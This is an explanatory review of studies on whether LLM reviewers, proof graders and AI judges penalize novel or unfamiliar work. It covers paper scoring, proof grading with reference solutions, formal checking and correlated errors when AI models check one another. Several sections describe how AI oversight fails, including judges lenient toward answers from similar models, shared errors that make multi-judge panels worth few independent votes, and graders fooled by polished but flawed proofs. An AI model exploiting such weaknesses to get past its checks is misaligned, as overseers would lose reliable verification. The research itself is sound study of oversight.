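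None of these correlations controls for quality. A disruptive paper may deserve a low score if it is badly written or its experiments are weak, so the results don't establish that LLMs score disruptive papers lower than equally good ones. The index also doesn't measure whether a paper is correct, and it can't be calculated until other researchers have had time to cite the paper.

LLM reviewers generally gave higher scores than people did. When given the full text, the nine models had average scores of 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, while the typical human score was between 3 and 7. A disruptive paper could therefore get a higher score from an LLM than from a person and still rank lower among all the papers the LLM reviewed.

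### LLM-written papers

An LLM reviewer might also favor papers written by LLMs, regardless of their ideas. Li, Gu and colleagues reported this in *LLM-REVal* in October 2025 and later repeated the test with newer models. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics. The LLM-written papers contained predicted results instead of real experimental ones, but the researchers made the claimed improvements no larger than those in the matching human papers.

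| LLM reviewer | Average score, human-written | Average score, LLM-written | Human-written papers accepted | LLM-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

A preference for related models can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.5 had the largest gap in average score. Length bias can't either, because the LLM-written papers were shorter.

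The researchers then chose the 15 pairs in which LLM reviewers most strongly favored the LLM-written paper and showed each pair to two people, who didn't know who had written the papers. People preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the LLM-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. This difference could easily be chance.

The choice of pairs with extreme scores also matters, because such scores are often partly due to chance. A second reviewer of any kind would probably favor the LLM-written papers less strongly. People didn't share the LLMs' preference in these 15 pairs, but this can't show which papers they would prefer in all 100.

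Two other results are more informative because they come closer to comparing papers of equal quality. When an LLM rewrote 40% of a human-written paper without changing its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Papers about the failures, risks or limitations of existing models scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even when human reviewers had given both the same score.

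Papers about limitations challenge existing work, though they aren't necessarily novel. Li and colleagues suspect that training LLMs to give positive responses makes them less favorable to negative findings. If so, this training could also lead them to give lower ratings to a paper that refutes an accepted result.

### Confident wording

The way authors express uncertainty also affects their scores. In October 2026, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write two versions of 504 ICLR papers. One used confident language and the other hedged its claims with words such as "appears" and "tend". Six LLM reviewers scored the versions separately:

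| LLM reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores, confident and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 |

With a passing score of 4.5, Claude accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers, and only the hedged version of 2.8%.

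Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the hedged version below the original paper, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly above it. The hedged versions also hedged unusually often, with 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Some of the penalty may be deserved, because "appears to solve the problem" is a weaker claim than "solves the problem."

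Even so, this could hurt new work. Authors who contradict an accepted result have good reason to be cautious, and an LLM reviewer may treat their caution as a weakness.

The researchers also rewrote the papers in styles associated with native and non-native English writers, without adding grammatical errors. The native style used a more varied vocabulary, but neither style had a significant advantage with any reviewer. Some changes in wording therefore don't seem to affect LLM reviewers, although the study didn't measure how predictable the two styles were.

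### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of these studies suggest that LLMs overrate novelty and others that they underrate it, but the same judge can do both. Suppose experts give three ideas novelty ratings of 1, 3 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 4. The judge's ratings are two-thirds of a point too high on average, but its rating for the most original idea is one point too low.

LLM reviews of whole papers show a similar pattern. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that LLMs used a narrower range of scores than people did on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave higher scores to papers selected for talks than to those selected for posters, but none of the three LLMs did.

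The studies also measure different things. An originality score for a research question can reward an idea for sounding unlike earlier work, while an overall score for a paper also depends on whether the reviewer finds its claims believable and important. A judge may therefore overrate a polished variation on existing work, which sounds new and contradicts nothing, and underrate a paper that contradicts what the judge has learned. No study here tested both tendencies in the same judge on work of equal quality, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

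Part of the disagreement comes from using different reviewers. In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewing system called SEA judged the work to be novel in 83% of its comments on novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another system, DeepReview. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that LLMs often overlooked novelty when listing a paper's weaknesses. A reviewer that ignores novelty may score an unoriginal paper too highly without preferring familiar ideas.

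### Human reviewers' record on novel work

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) cites earlier work on penalties for novelty in journal peer review. Huang tested whether ICLR reviewers had recognized papers that later changed the direction of research, using 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025. The disruption index works poorly when papers have few citations, so Huang mainly used a newer measure, which compares a paper's place among the work it builds on with its place among the work that follows it.

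Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.003), and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average (0.760 and 0.762). So ICLR reviewers neither penalized nor recognized future disruption.

This comparison covers only papers that Huang could find in the citation network. About 71% of rejected submissions never appeared elsewhere, so nobody knows what influence they might have had. Rejection may also have reduced the influence of those that did appear.

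Reviewers seemed to underrate papers that connected separate topics. On average, these papers ranked 15 percentile points higher on later disruption than on review scores. Part of this gap comes from how Huang chose the papers, because each had to influence at least two topics to be included.

LLMs are not clearly better at spotting such papers. Huang had GPT-4o-mini rate each paper's potential for disruption from its title and abstract. In random pairs of one paper from the most-cited 2% and one from the rest, the model rated the highly cited paper higher 42% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. But the prompt told the model to rate disruption separately from citations, so this is a poor test of whether it followed its instructions.

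Human scores may be better than LLM scores at predicting citations. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared five ways of using LLMs to review ICLR 2025 submissions. Human scores tracked citations more closely than any of these methods did, but one method that scored papers in groups of five added some information that the human scores lacked.

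Akella and colleagues found the reverse for gpt-oss-120b, but their dataset included highly cited papers that reviewers had missed and less-cited papers that reviewers had overrated. It left out the papers that reviewers had correctly rated low, which makes human judgment look worse than it was.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In an experiment at another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 25.9% of them. This inconsistency is unfair to individual authors, but it can help unusual work, because a paper that one committee rejects may succeed with another. Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 in which AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. If LLM reviewers share a dislike of some kind of new work, resubmitting it to another LLM reviewer won't help much.

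## Grading correct but unexpected proofs and solutions

Mathematics allows a cleaner test than paper review because a proof is either valid or not, regardless of what reviewers think, while a paper's novelty can't be checked against a correct answer. The theorem and the correctness can stay the same while only the method varies. For example, a fair judge should accept a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² whether it uses induction or builds a square from L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and more dots.

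A direct test of whether LLM judges penalize unfamiliar proofs would collect correct proofs, sort them by how common their method is, and compare how often judges fail the proofs in each group. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared LLM judges with expert graders, but none sorted proofs this way. They provide indirect evidence, such as how often judges fail correct proofs of any kind and why.

### Judges pass bad proofs more often than they fail good ones

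In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics problems. Experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1 and were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution. Seven LLM judges then scored the same proofs. The table counts a score of 0.9 or more as a pass. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the judges' overall pass rates and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

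| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | About 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | About 9% |

False acceptance was the bigger problem for all three, but a low false rejection rate doesn't rule out a strong penalty on unusual methods. If one correct proof in ten used an unusual method, GPT-5.2 Pro could reject nearly 90% of those and no others, and its overall false rejection rate would still be about 9%.

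Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 failed correct proofs because they departed from standard templates. They give a similar explanation for why Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 scored answers about algorithms slightly lower than experts did. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers didn't classify the methods.

Their results by subject don't fit the guess well. In complex analysis, where many proofs follow a standard recipe, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than experts did, apparently because they marked proofs down for skipping steps that experts take for granted. In combinatorics, where a proof often needs a new construction, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 higher than experts did. A penalty on unfamiliar methods should produce the opposite pattern. But the models wrote much better proofs in complex analysis than in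 combinatorics, and a judge's mistakes can only lower the score of a perfect proof or raise the score of a worthless one.

Reward models that score each step of a solution make the same kind of mistake. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One cause is that correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, since even a failed solution usually contains many good steps before its first serious mistake.

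### What a reference solution changes

In October 2025, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested what a grader needs to see. Three models wrote 435 proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored them from 0 to 7. LLM graders then scored the same proofs with or without a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points. The table shows how far the scores were from the experts' on average, and whether they were too high (+) or too low (−):

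| What the grader saw besides the problem and the proof | o3: average error | o3: bias | GPT-5: average error | GPT-5: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 1.71 | +1.03 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 1.40 | +0.80 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.02 | −0.18 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.06 | +0.30 |

Without either aid, o3 overscored weak proofs (those with 0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. Adding both aids raised its scores for strong proofs (5 to 7 points) by 0.8 points. Without the aids, o3 could have been marking down strong proofs that used unexpected methods, but a simpler explanation for both results is that a grader gives middling scores when it can't tell how much progress a proof has made.

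The researchers also read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the aids differed most, all by at least 4 points. Of these, 80% were polished but had a basic logical error. For example, o3 gave a proof for a 2022 Putnam Competition problem 7 points without the aids, but 1 with them, after finding that a key inequality failed. These cases show that polished writing can lead a grader to accept a bad argument, but they don't show that graders mark down correct proofs for an unusual style.

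Ma and colleagues' best grader took the median of five scores from o3, which was given both aids. It underscored 12.2% of proofs by more than a point and overscored 10.8%. The researchers then read 50 proofs that the grader had often misjudged. They found that the common causes of underscoring were penalizing a false start that the author had abandoned, penalizing one flaw twice, and demanding proof of trivial steps. They didn't list unusual methods as a common cause. This is some evidence against a large penalty for unusual methods, although AI-written answers to competition problems may rarely use them.

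The grader sometimes overscored a proof because its sections and lemmas resembled the marking scheme, even though its central claim was false. This can put a correct but unexpected answer at a relative disadvantage.

### Does a reference tie the grader to one method?

A reference solution shows one way to solve a problem, but a grader may treat it as the only way. The risk is clearest when the reference is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from a deliberately false reference.

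Many grading prompts include a rule against penalizing correct solutions that differ from the reference. One prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity" and allows different techniques. Another, in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), instructs the judge to solve the problem independently and notes that the student's solution doesn't have to match the reference.

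Ma and colleagues came closest to testing such a rule. They gave graders the same reference and marking scheme with either flexible instructions, which allowed equal credit for valid alternatives, or strict ones, which penalized any deviation:

| Grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |
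| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that strong models can apply a marking scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. But the strict instructions lowered the scores all three graders gave by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which would make an overly generous grader more accurate and one that was already about right less accurate, whether or not any proof used an alternative method. The strict instructions are clearly riskier for a proof that uses a new method, even with a grader whose average error they reduce.

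When the judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct, a reference solution makes little difference. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) had models judge 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. Adding the reference solution changed GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 89.0%, o3's from 83.1% to 85.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Gemini's drop amounts to only about eight proofs. If references made judges reject every alternative method, accuracy should have fallen more consistently. However, the reference could have caused a few false rejections while preventing a similar number of false acceptances, which would leave overall accuracy about the same.

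Partial credit depends more on the expected method. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts who reviewed early versions complained that the points usually followed the official solution's steps. For one olympiad problem, the official scheme gave points for the strength of the bound a student proved, by any method. The AI-written scheme gave points for steps toward the official proof, so a student who proved a weaker bound in another way could get nothing.

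One way to loosen the tie is to use several references. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their system works in five steps:

1. Group the reference solutions by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break the reference into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among them.
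5. Look for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and assign a score.

On one set of competition proofs, this reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error from 2.32 points to 1.49. A version that gave points for proving the same or equivalent intermediate results reduced it further, to 1.26. On a second set, the errors were 1.76, 1.26 and 1.20, in the same order. Giving credit for results instead of particular steps penalizes alternative methods less, and here it did not make the grading less accurate.

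The fifth step is sound in principle, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can't contradict each other. But a grader might mistake a difference for a contradiction, for instance if the two proofs define a quantity differently. The risk is greatest when a proof uses a method that none of the forum users thought of, because even the closest reference will be a poor match. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test such proofs separately.

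### Rules against unfamiliar tools

Sometimes an exam penalizes unfamiliar methods on purpose. Ma and colleagues told the models writing the proofs that they could use a theorem only if it was well known, for example if it had a Wikipedia page. A proof that used an advanced result from a research paper would earn zero. This rule makes sense in a competition, where an obscure theorem might solve the problem by itself. But a reward model trained on grades that follow such a rule could learn to give low scores to proofs that use the advanced results research needs.

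A written rule may not have much effect on a judge, though. Gonzalez and colleagues used two sets of grading criteria, one of which penalized advanced theorems that the course hadn't covered unless the author derived them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated almost equally with the experts' scores under both (0.67 with the penalty and 0.69 without). The judges' average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926. The judges may have ignored the rule, or few of the proofs may have broken it.

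### Newer models on olympiad proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) tested newer graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, using 48 flawed or complete solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement with experts by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences in score more than small ones (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Two experts grading independently reached 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme, and no model reached 0.70 even with them.

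These are the results for four models that had both aids and graded each solution once:

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Bias (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 |

The reference and the scheme didn't help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with experts more without either, because they often invented details and failed to follow the reference.

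The researchers made the test solutions by inserting errors into reference solutions, so every one followed the expected method. This let them control what was wrong with each proof but left alternative methods untested. The close resemblance to the reference may also have made graders overlook errors, which would explain part of the overscoring. Graders might have given a lower score to an equally flawed proof by another method, or to a correct one. All four models in the table are also older or smaller than the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

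### When the problem itself is false

A solver may also surprise the judge by refusing to prove what the problem asks. This resembles research, where a correct result sometimes refutes what everyone expected. Gonzalez and colleagues describe several such cases but don't report how common they are.

One problem asked for a proof that a graph has a unique minimum spanning tree if and only if it has two stated properties. (A minimum spanning tree is a set of edges that connects every point with the lowest total weight.) One direction of the claim is false. When a solver gave a counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 accepted it but reduced the score to 0.75 because the solver hadn't proved the statement as given. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview called a solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but still took off 0.1.

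These deductions are unfair, but the scores may not have been too low. DeepSeek-V3 also praised the solver for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. An expert who graded GPT-5 Pro's answer to the same problem called that claim wrong and gave the answer 0.25. If both were grading the same answer, DeepSeek-V3 gave the solver points for a mistake, in addition to taking off points for its correct objection.

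Judges also rewarded "proofs" of false statements. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false claim, and one solver "proved" it by asserting that K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain. It isn't, because no single polynomial generates the ideal of all polynomials without a constant term. The experts scored that answer 0. Nearly all the LLM judges gave 0.9 to answers to this problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

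Human graders can do this too. On another algebra problem, the experts' comments on three answers mention a fault in the problem statement. GPT-5 Pro's answer got 0 with the comment that it "states the claim is false", though that may well have been the right response.

A judge that assumes the problem is correct will usually be right, since textbooks and exams contain few false theorems. This assumption is dangerous in research, where the main question may be whether the statement is true. A developer could ask the judge to check the statement before grading the proof, but Gonzalez and colleagues didn't test this.

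### What formal proof checking changes

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a small program can check that every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker doesn't compare the proof with earlier ones, so it accepts any valid proof, however unusual. It also can't accept a proof of a false statement, such as the one about K[x, y], as long as the definitions in the code are right.

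Until recently, few AI-written proofs were formal. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing proofs in ordinary language, solved about 83% of the ones they tested. A private system had reached 50% with formal proofs.

By October 2026, the use of formal proofs had spread to research. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The other 400 or so depend on human readers or LLM judges,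 who may be influenced by how familiar an argument looks.

Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, a formal refutation of Euler's conjecture about fifth powers must state that there are positive whole numbers for which a⁵ + b⁵ + c⁵ + d⁵ = e⁵. If the author leaves out the word "positive", the checker will also accept a proof that uses 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is valid but doesn't refute the conjecture.

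The checker will reject a proof step that contains a sign error, but if the error is in the theorem statement or a definition, the checker may approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, especially for a famous conjecture that other mathematicians have already formalized. Statements in a new theory are harder to check because they may depend on many new definitions. A reader who expects a standard definition may miss a small change, or mistake a deliberate one for an error. Formal checking removes the advantage of familiar reasoning, but familiarity can still affect how people and LLM judges read the statement.

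## Does this penalize novel reasoning when AI checks AI?

A formal checker can settle only results that someone has written in its language. For other work, developers increasingly have one AI model check what another has produced. Akella and colleagues warn that this could push disruptive ideas further to the margins, since human peer review already favors conventional research. The worry rests on four premises:

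1. At equal correctness, judges favor familiar work.
2. New correct work is unfamiliar in a way that affects them.
3. The effect is large enough to change what they select.
4. No later step corrects the mistake.

If all four are true, a chain of AI checks will lose correct new work more often than correct conventional work. If any is false, judges may still be biased, but the bias won't cause this harm.

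### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

The cleanest evidence for the first premise comes from logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models short arguments and asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. An argument can pass this test and still end in nonsense: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

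| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted, immediate verdict | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid arguments accepted, immediate verdict | 33% | 2% |
| Valid arguments accepted, after reasoning | 99% | 93% |
| Invalid arguments accepted, after reasoning | 13% | 0% |

The model leaned toward believable conclusions in every row. Each logical form appeared with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, so believability gave no clue to validity, and relying on it wasn't sensible caution. The researchers also found that the model represented "true" and "valid" in similar ways internally. Adding the pattern for "true" to its activations could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid".

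But reasoning before the verdict cut the gap on valid arguments from 39 points to 6, and many judges now reason first. Judges may also do better on real claims, since the unbelievable conclusions in this test were all false. The test shows that belief can distort how a model judges an argument, but it doesn't show that the model rejects surprising truths.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested four frontier models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies, and found that step-by-step reasoning helped much less when a finding was counter-intuitive. For example, if reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 10 for an obvious finding, it would multiply them by only about 2.8 for a counter-intuitive one. Accuracy was unrelated to how often a finding had been cited, so the models seem to have struggled with results that defied expectations rather than with obscure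 ones. However, 40 findings is a small sample to divide into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive cases.

A further objection is that some judges reward novelty, or what looks like it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), LLM judges rated almost every research idea acceptable and gave AI-written hypotheses higher novelty scores than human ones. Developers can also reward surprise on purpose. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AutoDiscovery, an automated research system that favors hypotheses that are surprising given its language model's beliefs. According to the paper, the system counts too many hypotheses as surprising because it doesn't update those beliefs as discoveries come in.

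### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares the results. If its own answer is wrong, it may reject a correct one for being different. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models that judged one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems. As the problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but they didn't get consistently better or worse at catching wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the false rejection rate in the 2025 study rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution.

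A judge could plausibly reject a discovery this way. One trained on 1960 textbooks, for example, would conclude that the Sun never rises or sets on Mercury and would mark the correct length of its solar day, 176 Earth days, as wrong.

The figures for hard problems don't directly apply to novel work, though, because hard problems aren't necessarily new. An exam question can be hard because it needs a long but standard calculation. A new idea can also be easy to check once someone has written it down, as the counterexample to Euler's conjecture was.

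*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by measuring how rare correct answers were. A model answered each of 15,336 questions many times, and a judge ranked the explanations. On the questions the model answered correctly least often, the judge ranked a correct explanation above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

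Even when every group had exactly two correct and six wrong explanations, the judge did worse on questions that the model had rarely answered correctly, so following the majority it saw doesn't fully explain its errors. But this result doesn't show whether the judge did worse because correct answers were rare or because the questions were hard. In the main test, the same model produced and judged the answers, so it was also likely to misjudge questions it usually got wrong.

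There is some direct evidence that judges reject unusual methods. *SLMJury* (2026) found that small models used as judges rejected some correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. But in about 60% to 65% of their errors, the three best judges accepted a wrong solution. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that AI models had written to check other AI systems' work. It describes 16 that rejected valid solutions, in some cases because a solution used a permitted format that the program didn't allow for. The researchers picked these programs to explain known failures, so the 16 cases don't show how common the problem is.

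### Verifier gain and similar answers

Favoring familiar work matters most if it changes which work gets through. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. The models solved problems and marked answers correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

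Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and solver accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision is 54/66, or 82%, so the gain over the solver accuracy of 60% is 22 percentage points.

The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the solver's answers were more similar to their own. Lu and colleagues got a similar result when they measured similarity by log-likelihood. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose text was unusually predictable to them, even after the researchers adjusted for how predictable each solver's text was to judges in general.

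This shows that AI judges are lenient toward familiar errors, which is different from penalizing correct answers that are unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues report that larger models rejected fewer correct answers, but they don't report how false rejection relates to similarity.

Verifier gain can also stay the same when a judge rejects more correct answers. If the judge in the example accepted half as many answers of each kind, it would pass 27 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. Precision would still be 82% and the gain 22 points, but the judge would reject 33 correct answers instead of 6. That may not matter in the use Lu and colleagues had in mind, where the solver can keep trying until the judge accepts an answer, but in research a rejected discovery may not get a second try.

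Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by whether two models make the same mistakes:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 68% of the time if their answers were independent, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

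Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without reference answers. Judges tended to mark a larger share of a model's answers correct when the model was more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

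Even the lower figures could change a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

The share of answers marked correct includes both right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the judge rejected more correct answers from dissimilar models. If the judge can accept any number of answers, accepting an extra wrong one doesn't exclude a right one. But if it has to pick a single winner or fill a limited number of places, leniency toward similar models puts answers from other models at a disadvantage.

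The problem could be worse when the judge is weaker than the model it checks. One part of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating follows from the setup, because the judge can never credit a right answer to a question it got wrong. In practice, a judge reads the solution and can revise its answer, so this setup is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

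Reward models can also be very strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which one math reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An LLM judge in a different test was more lenient, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of correct ones.

The argument against the third premise is that even an imperfect judge may find rare correct answers more often than majority voting does. Ji and colleagues compared the two methods and found that when fewer than one in eight answers was correct, the judge's choice was right more often by 6 percentage points. However, voting almost never finds a rare correct answer, whereas choosing at random would find one up to an eighth of the time. The judge can therefore beat voting without being good at recognizing rare correct answers.

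Results also vary greatly between tasks. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked at questions where only a minority of the proposed answers were right. An LLM judge chose the right answer 72.7% of the time on competition math but only 6.7% of the time on grade-school math. Perhaps most solvers get an easy problem wrong only when it is misleading, and the judge makes the same mistake.

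### Three rounds of checking

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings. Of these, 900 are familiar and half of those are correct, while 100 are unfamiliar and only 20 of those are correct. The invented judge from the test for familiarity bias checks them. It accepts 95% of familiar truths, 80% of unfamiliar truths, 30% of familiar falsehoods and 10% of unfamiliar falsehoods. The table shows how many findings get through:

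| Checks | Unfamiliar truths (of 20) | Unfamiliar falsehoods (of 80) | Familiar truths (of 450) | Familiar falsehoods (of 450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 16 | 8 | 428 | 135 |
| Three independent rounds, all must accept | 10 | 0.1 | 386 | 12 |
| Three rounds that repeat the same errors | 16 | 8 | 428 | 135 |
| Three independent judges, majority decides | 18 | 2 | 447 | 97 |

A moderate penalty compounds over independent rounds of checking. Three rounds reject about half of the unfamiliar true findings but only 14% of the familiar ones, although they also remove nearly all the false findings.

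If the judges all make the same errors, the second and third rounds remove no more unfamiliar truths, but they leave 143 false findings with three approvals each, which may make them look far more trustworthy than they are. Under majority voting, three independent judges would keep more unfamiliar truths than a single judge.

Real judges fall between the two extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known better one. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

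effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. This is compatible with the benefit Lu and colleagues found from checking across families, because they tested smaller models and compared a judge with a solver, while Hossain and colleagues compared judges with one another.

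Kohli (2026) similarly found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine judges from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. But the task was to classify how two sentences relate, and the "correct" label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings.

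Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more accurate, which could weaken panels further. However, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with similar benchmark scores can still disagree in ways that change scientific conclusions. A panel of such models could catch some errors.

Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors limit second chances in hiring. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't the rate of wrongful rejection.

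The fourth premise also assumes that no person or experiment overrules the judges. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, describes a system in which one AI model tries to refute another's claims. The checker sometimes raises false alarms, for instance by misreading a convention or demanding needless generality, and a human dismisses them. A correct but unusual argument can therefore survive a mistaken objection, though the author didn't measure how well this human review works. The human sees only what the checker flags, so a flawed lemma that both models accept could go unnoticed.

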